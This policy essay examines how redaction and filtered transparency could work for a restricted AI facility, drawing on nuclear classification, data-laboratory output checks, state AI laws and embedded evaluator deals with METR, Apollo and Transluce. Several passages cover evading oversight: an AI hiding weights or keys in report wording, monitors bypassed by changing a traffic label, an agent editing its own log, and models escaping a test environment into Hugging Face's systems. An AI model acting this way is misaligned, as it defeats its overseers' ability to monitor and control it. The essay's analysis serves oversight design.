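Governments have made decisions like these about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, under a category called Restricted Data that Congress created in 1946, and it stays secret until officials decide to release it. Under rules the Department of Energy adopted in 1997, those officials must weigh much the same things: whether the information is already so widely known that keeping it secret would discredit the classification system, how much it would help an adversary build weapons, and whether releasing it would benefit public discussion.

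Most reviewers use a classification guide, which lists topics in detail and gives a ruling on each, instead of weighing all this again for every document. Specialists decide each topic once, and reviewers with much less expertise can then apply the decision to thousands of pages. The rulings can be worded very precisely. In 1979 the department declassified a one-sentence statement that, in a hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate component containing the fusion fuel. It added that "any elaboration of this statement will be classified".

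A guide for AI could work in the same way. It might let reviewers disclose that a model uses a mixture of experts, for example, but not how it assigns work among them. The two governments would negotiate the guide in advance, when no particular company risked embarrassment, which should reduce disputes over individual reports. But AI research changes faster than weapon design. The guide wouldn't cover a method invented last month, and new methods need the most protection. The governments would have to treat anything unlisted as secret until specialists had ruled on it, much as with Restricted Data.

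The nuclear record also shows that secrecy can work badly once the facts are public. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. Officials dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

Reviewers also withhold too much by mistake. In 2006 the office that oversees US government secrecy audited more than 25,000 records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives. In a sample of 1,353, it found that 24 per cent clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12 per cent were questionable, even though the reviewers were trained and had written standards. These records had already been public, so they are not typical of all secrets.

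### Output checking in secure data laboratories

Statistical offices have a similar problem on a smaller scale. They hold tax, health and business records that researchers want to study, and they must ensure that no published result identifies a particular person or firm. Many use the "Five Safes", a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. An office using it asks whether the project is appropriate, whether the researchers are trained and trustworthy, whether the setting prevents copying, whether the data have been stripped of names, and whether the outputs are safe to release.

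Researchers work inside the laboratory, on site or through a locked-down remote connection, and cannot take anything out themselves. They submit each table or chart to the staff, who check it and send out the approved version. This resembles filtered transparency, except that the output is a statistical table instead of the auditors' report.

For many outputs the checkers have numerical rules. Guidelines that several European statistical offices drew up around 2010 suggest these:

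- Each cell of a table should describe at least 10 people or firms.
- No cell should hold more than 90 per cent of its row or column. If 95 of a firm's 100 workers have some illness, a reader learns something about nearly all of them.
- The largest contributor should supply no more than half of a cell's total. Otherwise a sector's combined turnover comes close to revealing that of its biggest company.
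- A statistical model should have at least 10 degrees of freedom, which means roughly 10 more observations than quantities to estimate.

The exact numbers are conventions. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, has researchers remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five. Checkers may relax a threshold if the researcher shows that a result is harmless, or tighten it if the subject is sensitive.

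Data laboratories publish their thresholds, but they rarely publish how often a checker passes something that should have stayed inside. In the best-known measurement, researchers at the US Census Bureau took tables from the 2010 census that had passed every check and used them to reconstruct a record for each resident. For 46 per cent of the population, the reconstruction matched the confidential record exactly. By linking the results to commercial data, they could confirm the identities of about 17 per cent. The demographer Steven Ruggles and others have objected that chance alone would produce many of the matches. The experiment is still strong evidence that checkers have to consider releases together, because tables that are harmless separately can reveal a great deal in combination.

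The thresholds themselves would be of limited use in an AI facility. A data laboratory protects facts about individuals and can make its method of analysis public, whereas an AI facility would often have to protect the method. No minimum count makes an idea safe to release, since one sentence can contain all of it. The rules would suit averages over many test questions, but a person would need to read the transcript of a single test, as with the record of a single patient. Output checkers also deal mainly with honest researchers who make mistakes, while auditors from rival states would have to consider that somebody might be smuggling information out.

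### Data hidden in ordinary text

The AI Futures Project warns that filtered reports could carry hidden copies of model weights. It gives this as a reason to seal the site completely, but the danger also exists under filtered transparency. The writer would encode the weights in choices between equally natural words, as with model outputs.

Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit of information per letter, which is about five bits per word. Even a perfect code could not hide much more data than that in prose that still read naturally. A 10,000-word report could therefore hide roughly 50,000 bits, or six kilobytes. A thief would need about 160 million such reports to send out a one-terabyte model.

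The warning applies to weights only if the facility releases enormous amounts of material, such as millions of machine-written reports or large attachments of images and data. Small secrets could leak through much less material. Two reports could hold a 10-kilobyte description of a training method, and the 256-bit key to an encrypted weights file would fit into about 50 words. The key could be very useful to someone who had already stolen the encrypted file from an inference datacenter.

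Staff hardly need such a code, because they can memorise a method or even a key and take it home. But if an AI system drafted or edited the reports, their text might be its only way to send a message out of the site. It might do this because an intruder had tampered with it or because it was pursuing some aim of its own. This is a good reason to have people write the final wording.

Fixed formats limit hidden data more reliably than any search for suspicious phrases. A form with 30 questions and four permitted answers to each can carry at most 60 bits, so a thief would need five forms to send a 256-bit key. Rounding also reduces the room for hidden data. A score between 0 and 100 with three decimal places can take about 100,000 values and hide nearly 17 bits, while a score rounded to a whole number can hide fewer than seven.

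Scher describes an AI system that would read all the code at a research organisation and report only findings about compliance, for instance that a certain program contains a forbidden kind of training algorithm. Human inspectors would not see the code. Scher points out that somebody would still have to verify that the review takes place every time, that nobody has tricked the AI, and that the AI is not sabotaging the review.

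Some reports need free text because nobody can design a form that covers everything that might go wrong. The governments could limit the length of these reports, ban images and attachments, and publish on a fixed timetable so that the release time carries no signal. An auditor from the other country could also rewrite the text in different words on a clean computer. Rewriting destroys a code that depends on the choice of words, but not one that depends on the facts, such as which experiments the report mentions or in what order.

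### What the law now allows companies to remove

AI companies already redact documents that they have to publish, and three sets of rules govern how they do it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act, which was brought closely into line with SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In Europe, enforcement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models starts in August 2026, and companies may comply by following the Code of Practice or by other suitable means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

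| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing text from public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with another law | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain each removal | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | The same | None |
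| How long the company keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | At least ten years for detailed documentation |
| Who receives the full text | The redaction clause gives no one a right to it | The same | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law requires removals |

Under both American laws, a redaction must be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, and avoiding embarrassment is not one of them. The developer initially decides what is necessary. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but it may leave out any part of the explanation that would reveal the secret, so in extreme cases readers might see little more than the words "trade secret".

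Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could limit selective redaction, since a developer that removed every failed test and kept every success might break the rule even if each remaining sentence was true. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for a frontier AI company, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more.

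According to a summary on Mondaq, an earlier version of the RAISE Act required large developers to make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The redaction clause that replaced this requirement only requires developers to keep the unredacted text. Large developers must still send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California has a similar requirement, and both states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws.

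In Europe, a company that follows the Code gives the regulator, the AI Office, nearly everything and the public much less. The AI Office receives the unredacted safety report on each model and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents the company from picking only flattering examples. The company must also tell the AI Office about new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and describe the model's architecture in detail on request. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the company can cut material from it without marking or explaining the cuts.

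All these rules would work less well for a restricted facility. If the United States and China could each redact reports on "national security" grounds, each could remove almost any technical detail about its own companies' work. The European exception could also become very broad. If the United States classified its frontier algorithms, as it once classified bomb designs, American companies would have to redact the reports that the AI Office now receives in full, and European regulators would then know little more than the public.

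The American rules may also change soon. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. A bipartisan federal draft bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

For a joint facility, the most useful parts to borrow are probably the American duty to explain each redaction and the European practice of giving the full text to one body outside the company. The explanations are of little use unless someone can check them against the text that was removed.

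### An illustration: one report at three redaction levels

The following example is invented. Auditors at a restricted facility write a report on a new model that contains six items:

- **Capability score:** the model completed 62 per cent of a set of research-engineering tasks.
- **Compute used:** training took 4 × 10²⁷ operations.
- **New optimiser:** researchers devised a better version of the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.
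- **Data recipe:** the report lists the mixture of training data and the methods used to clean it.
- **Monitoring failure:** for nine days, the monitoring software missed an AI agent that was editing its own activity log.
- **Safety argument:** the company argues that it can safely use the model for research inside the facility, partly because the new optimiser does not teach models to conceal things.

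A lightly redacted report might suit a panel of outside experts who have signed secrecy agreements and read it in a guarded room. The public would normally get a moderately redacted version, but the governments might switch to a heavily redacted one if they suspected that a covert project was already under way.

| Item | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Exact score, the tasks and some random transcripts | "About 60 per cent", with a description of the test | Above or below each agreed danger threshold |
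| Compute used | Exact figure | "Between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations" | Within the agreed limit, or not |
| New optimiser | What it changes, without formula or code | That the training method changed, and how safety tests came out | Removed, with the gap marked |
| Data recipe | Main types of data and their shares | Which dangerous subjects the company excluded | That auditors checked the exclusions |
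| Monitoring failure | Full account | What happened and for how long; the cause after repair | Date, severity and whether it is repaired |
| Safety argument | Everything except the optimiser's formula | Claims, main evidence and known gaps | Conclusion and any auditor's dissent |

The score and the compute figure are each nearly harmless alone, but together they reveal how good the secret methods are. Suppose an older public model reached the same score with 12 × 10²⁷ operations. A reader can divide that number by the facility's compute figure and find a threefold gain in efficiency. A rival would then know that searching for such methods is worth the money. Under moderate redaction, the reader knows only that the gain is between 1.2 and 12, and the rounded score makes even that range less certain. Heavy redaction hides the gain, but the public can still see whether the model has passed a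 threshold that the governments promised to monitor. The experts get the exact figures and the transcripts because they have to judge whether the test was hard enough.

Even the experts do not see the optimiser's formula, because it might fill only half a page and a covert project could test it on a handful of chips. They learn what the optimiser changes, since that may suggest a danger the auditors overlooked. The public version reports the consequences for safety but omits the mechanism. The heavily redacted version hides even the existence of a new optimiser, so the redacted passage has only a general label such as "training methods".

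A data recipe is longer and harder to copy. Someone who learns that a company used a certain type of data still has to obtain that data, which may take years to collect. But the list of how much of each type was used is short and useful, so only the experts see it. Everyone else mainly needs to know whether the company removed material on subjects such as engineered viruses, and under heavy redaction they have to take the auditors' word for it.

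Every version reports the monitoring failure, even though it is the item the operator would most like to remove, because the public has the strongest claim to it. The only good reason to keep the cause secret is that an intruder or another AI agent could exploit the same weakness, and that reason ends once engineers have repaired it. The moderately redacted version therefore withholds the cause for a limited time. The heavily redacted version withholds it indefinitely, because the details might reveal how the remaining monitors work.

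A competent outsider can use the moderately redacted version of the safety argument to check whether the conclusion would follow if the evidence were sound. The heavily redacted version doesn't allow this check, so it is closer to a certificate, like the signed statements that Scher suggests collecting from several employees in different divisions. Noting any auditor's disagreement reveals almost nothing secret and at least lets readers know that the inspectors were not unanimous.

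### When the safety evidence is the secret

Reviewers could deal with the capability score and the compute figure by rounding them slightly. The optimiser is much harder to redact because the safety argument depends on it. If the company says its new training procedure does not teach models to conceal things, an outside scientist would want to check by training a small model with it. To do that, the scientist would need the formula, which reveals the insight behind the procedure.

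The AI Futures Project gives a similar example. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it. A company might gain an advantage from a design that reasons instead in long strings of numbers, sometimes called "neuralese". It would have a motive to persuade the government that this is less dangerous than it sounds. Whether that is true depends on the details of the architecture that the company would most want to keep secret. A report could and should tell the public that the model's reasoning is no longer readable, but without those details outsiders could not judge the company's reasons for calling it safe.

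Suppose the auditors report that the monitors caught 94 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. That number is easy to release, but it means little unless readers know how cunning the attempts were. A full description of the attempts would help a human intruder avoid the monitors, and later models might learn to do the same if it ended up in their training data. The data recipe is hard to release because it lists the excluded material. A biologist could check that list for omissions, but it would also show someone trying to make a weapon what to read.

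One partial remedy is for the company to publish the same safety argument for an older model whose methods are already known, along with all the evidence. Outsiders could then find errors in the reasoning, although they still could not confirm that the new optimiser behaves like the old one. Another partial remedy is to let outsiders propose experiments for the auditors to run inside the facility, with only a short result released. This tests the secret method itself, but every result reveals a little about it, so the governments would have to limit the number of experiments.

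A simpler option is a treaty requiring the full safety argument, including the formula, to be published after a fixed number of years unless both governments renewed the secrecy. At today's pace, a three-year-old optimiser is of little use to a rival, but under the planned slowdown it would stay useful for longer. The public might not learn whether the safety argument was sound until long after the model was in use.

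## What has redaction done to outside assessments of AI companies so far?

In 2026 several AI companies let outside assessors examine non-public material, and in return kept some control over what the assessors published. No rival government took part, but the companies had real secrets and real reasons to hide things. They mostly let the assessors' conclusions stand, even unwelcome ones, and removed evidence instead.

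### When companies approve each fact

Four companies gave METR access to their internal models for its May report on frontier risks. They also answered a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how their staff used AI and how they monitored it. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. It wrote a private report for each company and a public report, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose in the public one.

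METR was able to publish at least one embarrassing fact about Anthropic that the company could easily have called a security secret. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to GovAI, the software covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting altered the label, and the monitors then missed the traffic entirely.

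The companies may also have been able to withdraw silently, which is a stronger power than redaction. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the exercise and so a weak source, any company could have withdrawn at any point, and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. An assessor can tell readers that something was redacted, but readers would not learn that a company had withdrawn after reading a bad private report. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen four results and thought the industry safer than it was.

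Approval also delayed outside criticism. According to the summary, METR began collecting information in late February, the companies reviewed the disclosures in April, and the public report came out in mid-May. Other researchers could not question the evidence for nearly three months.

### Conclusions without their evidence

METR has read fuller versions of Anthropic's own risk reports than the public has, which makes it easier to see what redaction hides. In February Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and then a revised one that it received on 3 March. It promised to publish a new review if the final public text differed in any way that affected its opinions. That promise is valuable to readers, who cannot compare the texts themselves.

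Later in the year METR did find such a difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

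Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the cuts. The public has learned from METR which way the published evidence was misleading, but not by how much or what kind of failure the examples involved.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The company's comments led to minor changes that didn't affect any conclusion. That is encouraging, but published reviews are poor evidence of how often companies use a veto, because a vetoed review would not have been published.

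Anthropic cut far more from METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

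Redaction again left in a conclusion unwelcome to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote that threshold itself, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and a change concerning the scope of redactions among recent changes to its safety policy. The company can therefore change the threshold and withhold evidence about whether its models have crossed it. METR checks both from outside the company, but it cannot show the public most of the analysis behind its findings.

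METR had only the internal risk report for the review that Anthropic left uncut, but it also had extensive internal data for the heavily redacted assessment. Two assessments are too few to establish a rule, and the difference may reflect their subjects, since evidence about faster research is probably more valuable to a competitor than evidence about misalignment. Still, it makes sense that deeper access would lead to more redaction, because assessors then base their conclusions on facts that outsiders would otherwise never learn, and those are the facts most worth hiding from rivals. Auditors in a restricted facility would see nearly everything, so they should expect to publish only a small part of the evidence behind their conclusions.

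METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protection has limits, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. A second opinion is most useful when experts could reasonably disagree, but nobody outside the two organisations has the material needed to give one.

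### From the September pledges to the first agreements

By then the companies had promised outsiders much more access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. GovAI describes his offer as ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by pledging employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

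These pledges mainly covered what evaluators could see, and the companies later settled much of what evaluators could publish. In late September OpenAI issued seven principles for outside assessors. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal practice for security flaws, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, since publishing that gives an attacker nothing.

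Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six METR staff equipment and workspace but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is a real concession, because the company had held a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. A company that can only redact must allow some version to be published, and readers can ask what is missing from it.

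### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a page dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

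| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for a team of six over four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own software platform |
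| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents, for six weeks |

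Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks much like contract work. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and it has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to also assess the company's monitors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the publication terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI reads the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may then tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

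Transluce has also agreed to publish no results about internal-only models. This goes further than anything Anthropic did to METR's conclusions, because it removes the findings as well as the evidence. The public also has the fewest other sources on these models, since nobody else outside the company can test them before release. If Transluce discovers that such a model deceives its testers, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but it cannot include the result in its public report.

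Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the deal.

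Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for proof in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes. But GovAI values interviews largely because staff know things that nobody has written down, and an evaluator will often be unable to prove those things independently.

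OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for further access. A refusal can do more harm than a redaction, because an evaluator who read a passage before it was redacted can say whether it mattered, but can only guess about data they never saw. Transluce will therefore publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### The dispute over employee-level access

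OpenAI presents these pilots as a first phase. It says it is giving models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power to Apollo. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also says the programme fulfils commitments it made under the White House Accord. He finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than that pledge. Two of the four assessors have also openly criticised it. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research,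 OpenAI confined the work to a single part of the training of a single model. Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might not reach a definitive result.

The critics seem right that this is not employee-level access. GovAI's standard is the same access as staff who do similar work inside the company, while OpenAI promises access to only "some" of what its researchers use. It is less clear whether OpenAI is retreating from the pledge or working up to it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

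Narrow access limits what even an unredacted report could establish. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) illustrates this with an incident from the summer, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. By the same reasoning, a clean result from one part of one training run would reveal little about the rest.

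A company's access terms can also improve during an assessment. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. After early versions of their report identified gaps, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days there. This exchange before publication added evidence to the report, but the investigators still could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

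### Proposed rules for disclosure

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Redaction is a particular problem for repeatability, because other researchers cannot repeat a test if the company has removed the transcripts and the description of the method, however much the original evaluators saw.

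GovAI has made the most detailed proposal on disclosure. Its main recommendations are:

- **Frequency:** evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering their findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the company has not yet addressed.
- **Company edits:** the company should see each report in advance and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator should keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.
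- **Escalation:** a senior employee should be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nothing else has worked.
- **Follow-up:** the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and report its progress.

GovAI also wants companies to grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to give the evaluator that reason. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already includes some of what GovAI wants, such as editorial control and a route to a board committee. But it falls short on internal models because it bans publishing any results about them, which is much broader than a narrow right to redact.

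GovAI warns that incident reports, board minutes and unredacted documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with an evaluator. A company that fears a lawsuit might therefore record or share less. GovAI suggests that the parties agree in advance how to respond to a legal demand, including by asking a court to keep sensitive material confidential.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify, reporting the results publicly. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI uses this method, with claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." This should make redaction less damaging, because evaluators must give a verdict on each claim agreed beforehand, even if the company later removes the evidence, and readers would easily notice a vague verdict. However,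 a developer might choose claims it can easily defend, so evaluators also need the freedom to pursue problems outside those claims. Apollo regards its principles as a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings do not affect development decisions.

### Who should hold the power to redact

A company knows best which details its competitors could use, but it also has the most reason to redact unfavorable findings. So far, the published cases give little sign that companies have used redaction to suppress criticism. But readers have to take much of this on trust, because the cuts can be compared with the reasons given for them only by the evaluators, who also depend on the company's goodwill for their next round of access.

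Giving evaluators the whole decision about redactions would create a different problem. An expert in AI safety might not realise that a rival can learn from a harmless-looking result which method works at full scale. The evaluator would also lose little if a trade secret leaked.

It seems best to let the company propose cuts to the evidence, on grounds both sides agreed beforehand, but give it no say over the conclusions. The evaluator would write the statement on how the cuts affected those conclusions. Someone who had read the full text and worked for neither side would settle disagreements about cuts. METR's agreements with Anthropic come fairly close to this, but do not appear to provide for an independent judge. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee is independent of management but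 belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

A government body, GovAI's last resort, could not be a neutral judge for a restricted facility, because the two governments would do the redacting themselves. However, neither government could dismiss the other's auditors as easily as a company can end a voluntary pilot, so the auditors would have less reason to soften their findings to keep their access.

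The governments could still protect the conclusions while revealing almost nothing secret. A treaty could require auditors to answer three yes-or-no questions in every report: whether anyone cut evidence, whether the conclusions depend on what was cut, and whether the full evidence looks worse than the published part. Neither government could remove the answers, which would carry at most three bits in total, far too little to describe a training method. If Anthropic's public risk report had included just the third answer, readers would have known from the start not to rely too heavily on its account of the monitoring.

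## May researchers and auditors leave, travel and talk?

Reviewers can delete a formula from a report, but the researcher who devised it still knows it after going home. That risk is accepted under filtered transparency. The AI Futures Project expects most leaked insights to get out through what researchers remember, yet its outline has no rules on where staff may live, whom they may meet or what happens when they resign. A joint facility would have to take such rules from security research and earlier secret sites.

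### Secrets short enough to say aloud

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) treats a defence of insights as broken once an attacker gets more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes from the past month. One kilobyte is about 170 words, or roughly a minute of speech.

Dean guessed in April 2025 that about 1,000 employees of a frontier company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. A competitor can hire these people instead of bribing them. A new employee also brings a sense of which ideas are worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the atomic bomb, considers this sense hard for spies to steal. Losing one good researcher to a covert project could therefore do more damage than losing a folder of notes.

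The RAND study gives the fullest account of how people leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten in writing, and also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker. Six of the 44 lines of attack are not on RAND's earlier list of attacks on model weights. One of the six is the former employee, who may not realise that some know-how is secret. Another is elicitation, in which an agent steers a friendly conversation, perhaps over a conference dinner, towards what they want to learn.

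The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes elicitation, bribery, blackmail, seduction and planted job candidates, as the most serious threat. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit former employees. Only three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence, so professional habit probably doesn't fully explain the ranking. But only one specialised in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than how much the defences would slow the work.

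### How many people can know

Suppose each person with access has the same small chance c of secretly working for a rival. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one such person is

P = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Dean starts with a c of 0.5 per cent and has it peaking at 1 per cent as rivals try harder. The starting figure is based on the rate of spies among the thousand most important staff of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the rate among all the project's employees below 0.1 per cent, but notes that the spies were unusually senior.

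| People with access | c = 0.1% | c = 0.5% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 greatly lowers the chance of a spy, but at Dean's starting rate the chance is still about two in five. Dean expected companies to make roughly this cut once AI could do most of the research. He thought full protection would also require moving the remaining researchers to an isolated site. The formula ignores screening, which should lower c, and recruitment by friends or relatives, which would make spies appear in clusters.

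A group of 100 also has fewer people who might spot a mistake in a safety case, so every cut in access slows the work and makes such mistakes more likely to be missed.

### What each security level asks of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what an organisation would need at each of RAND's five levels. Level 1 is ordinary computer security. Personnel rules start at level 2, and each later level adds to the rules of the levels below.

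| Level | Who may know what | Leaving and travelling | Checks on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Departing staff return devices, lose access and hear a reminder of their secrecy duties | Security training; a protected way to report abuses |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with a codeword, an access list and its own secrecy agreement | No new travel limits | Background screening, spot checks and software that flags unusual behaviour |
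| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people must act together to open the most sensitive material | Prior approval for foreign trips; remote work only from approved fixed sites; searches at the exit | Review of publications and social media; disclosure of risky relationships; compulsory holidays |
| 5 | One compartment per person for the top secrets; no discussion outside approved places | No remote work; the employer may ban trips and require staff to live on site | Clearance under a single country's system |

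The level 3 rules mostly govern what people do at work, and many defence contractors already follow similar ones. The level 4 rules also cover private life. Holidays are compulsory because a colleague who takes over someone's duties for two weeks may notice misuse that person was hiding.

Several of these measures work much better against people copying material than against people remembering what they learned. A guard at the exit can find a disk or a printout but can't detect what someone has memorized. The level 4 rules include "canary traps", in which different people receive slightly different versions of a document so that a leaked copy reveals its source. This doesn't identify a spy who retells the main idea in new words. The duty to disclose relationships catches people who are careless or under pressure, but not committed spies, because they will lie about their relationships.

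A filtered transparency site could adopt level 4 in full but not level 5, because its researchers go home. Only level 5 addresses operations that a government gives top priority, and a government that wanted a covert AI project to succeed would surely give it that priority.

### Compartments

The central measure in the RAND framework is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that few people, and ideally none, know all of them. The study illustrates this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power, and Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

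At level 1, Chen can read the recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, somebody on that team writes a version without the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, Chen's copy carries a hidden marker, and her computer restricts the export of anything she writes based on it.

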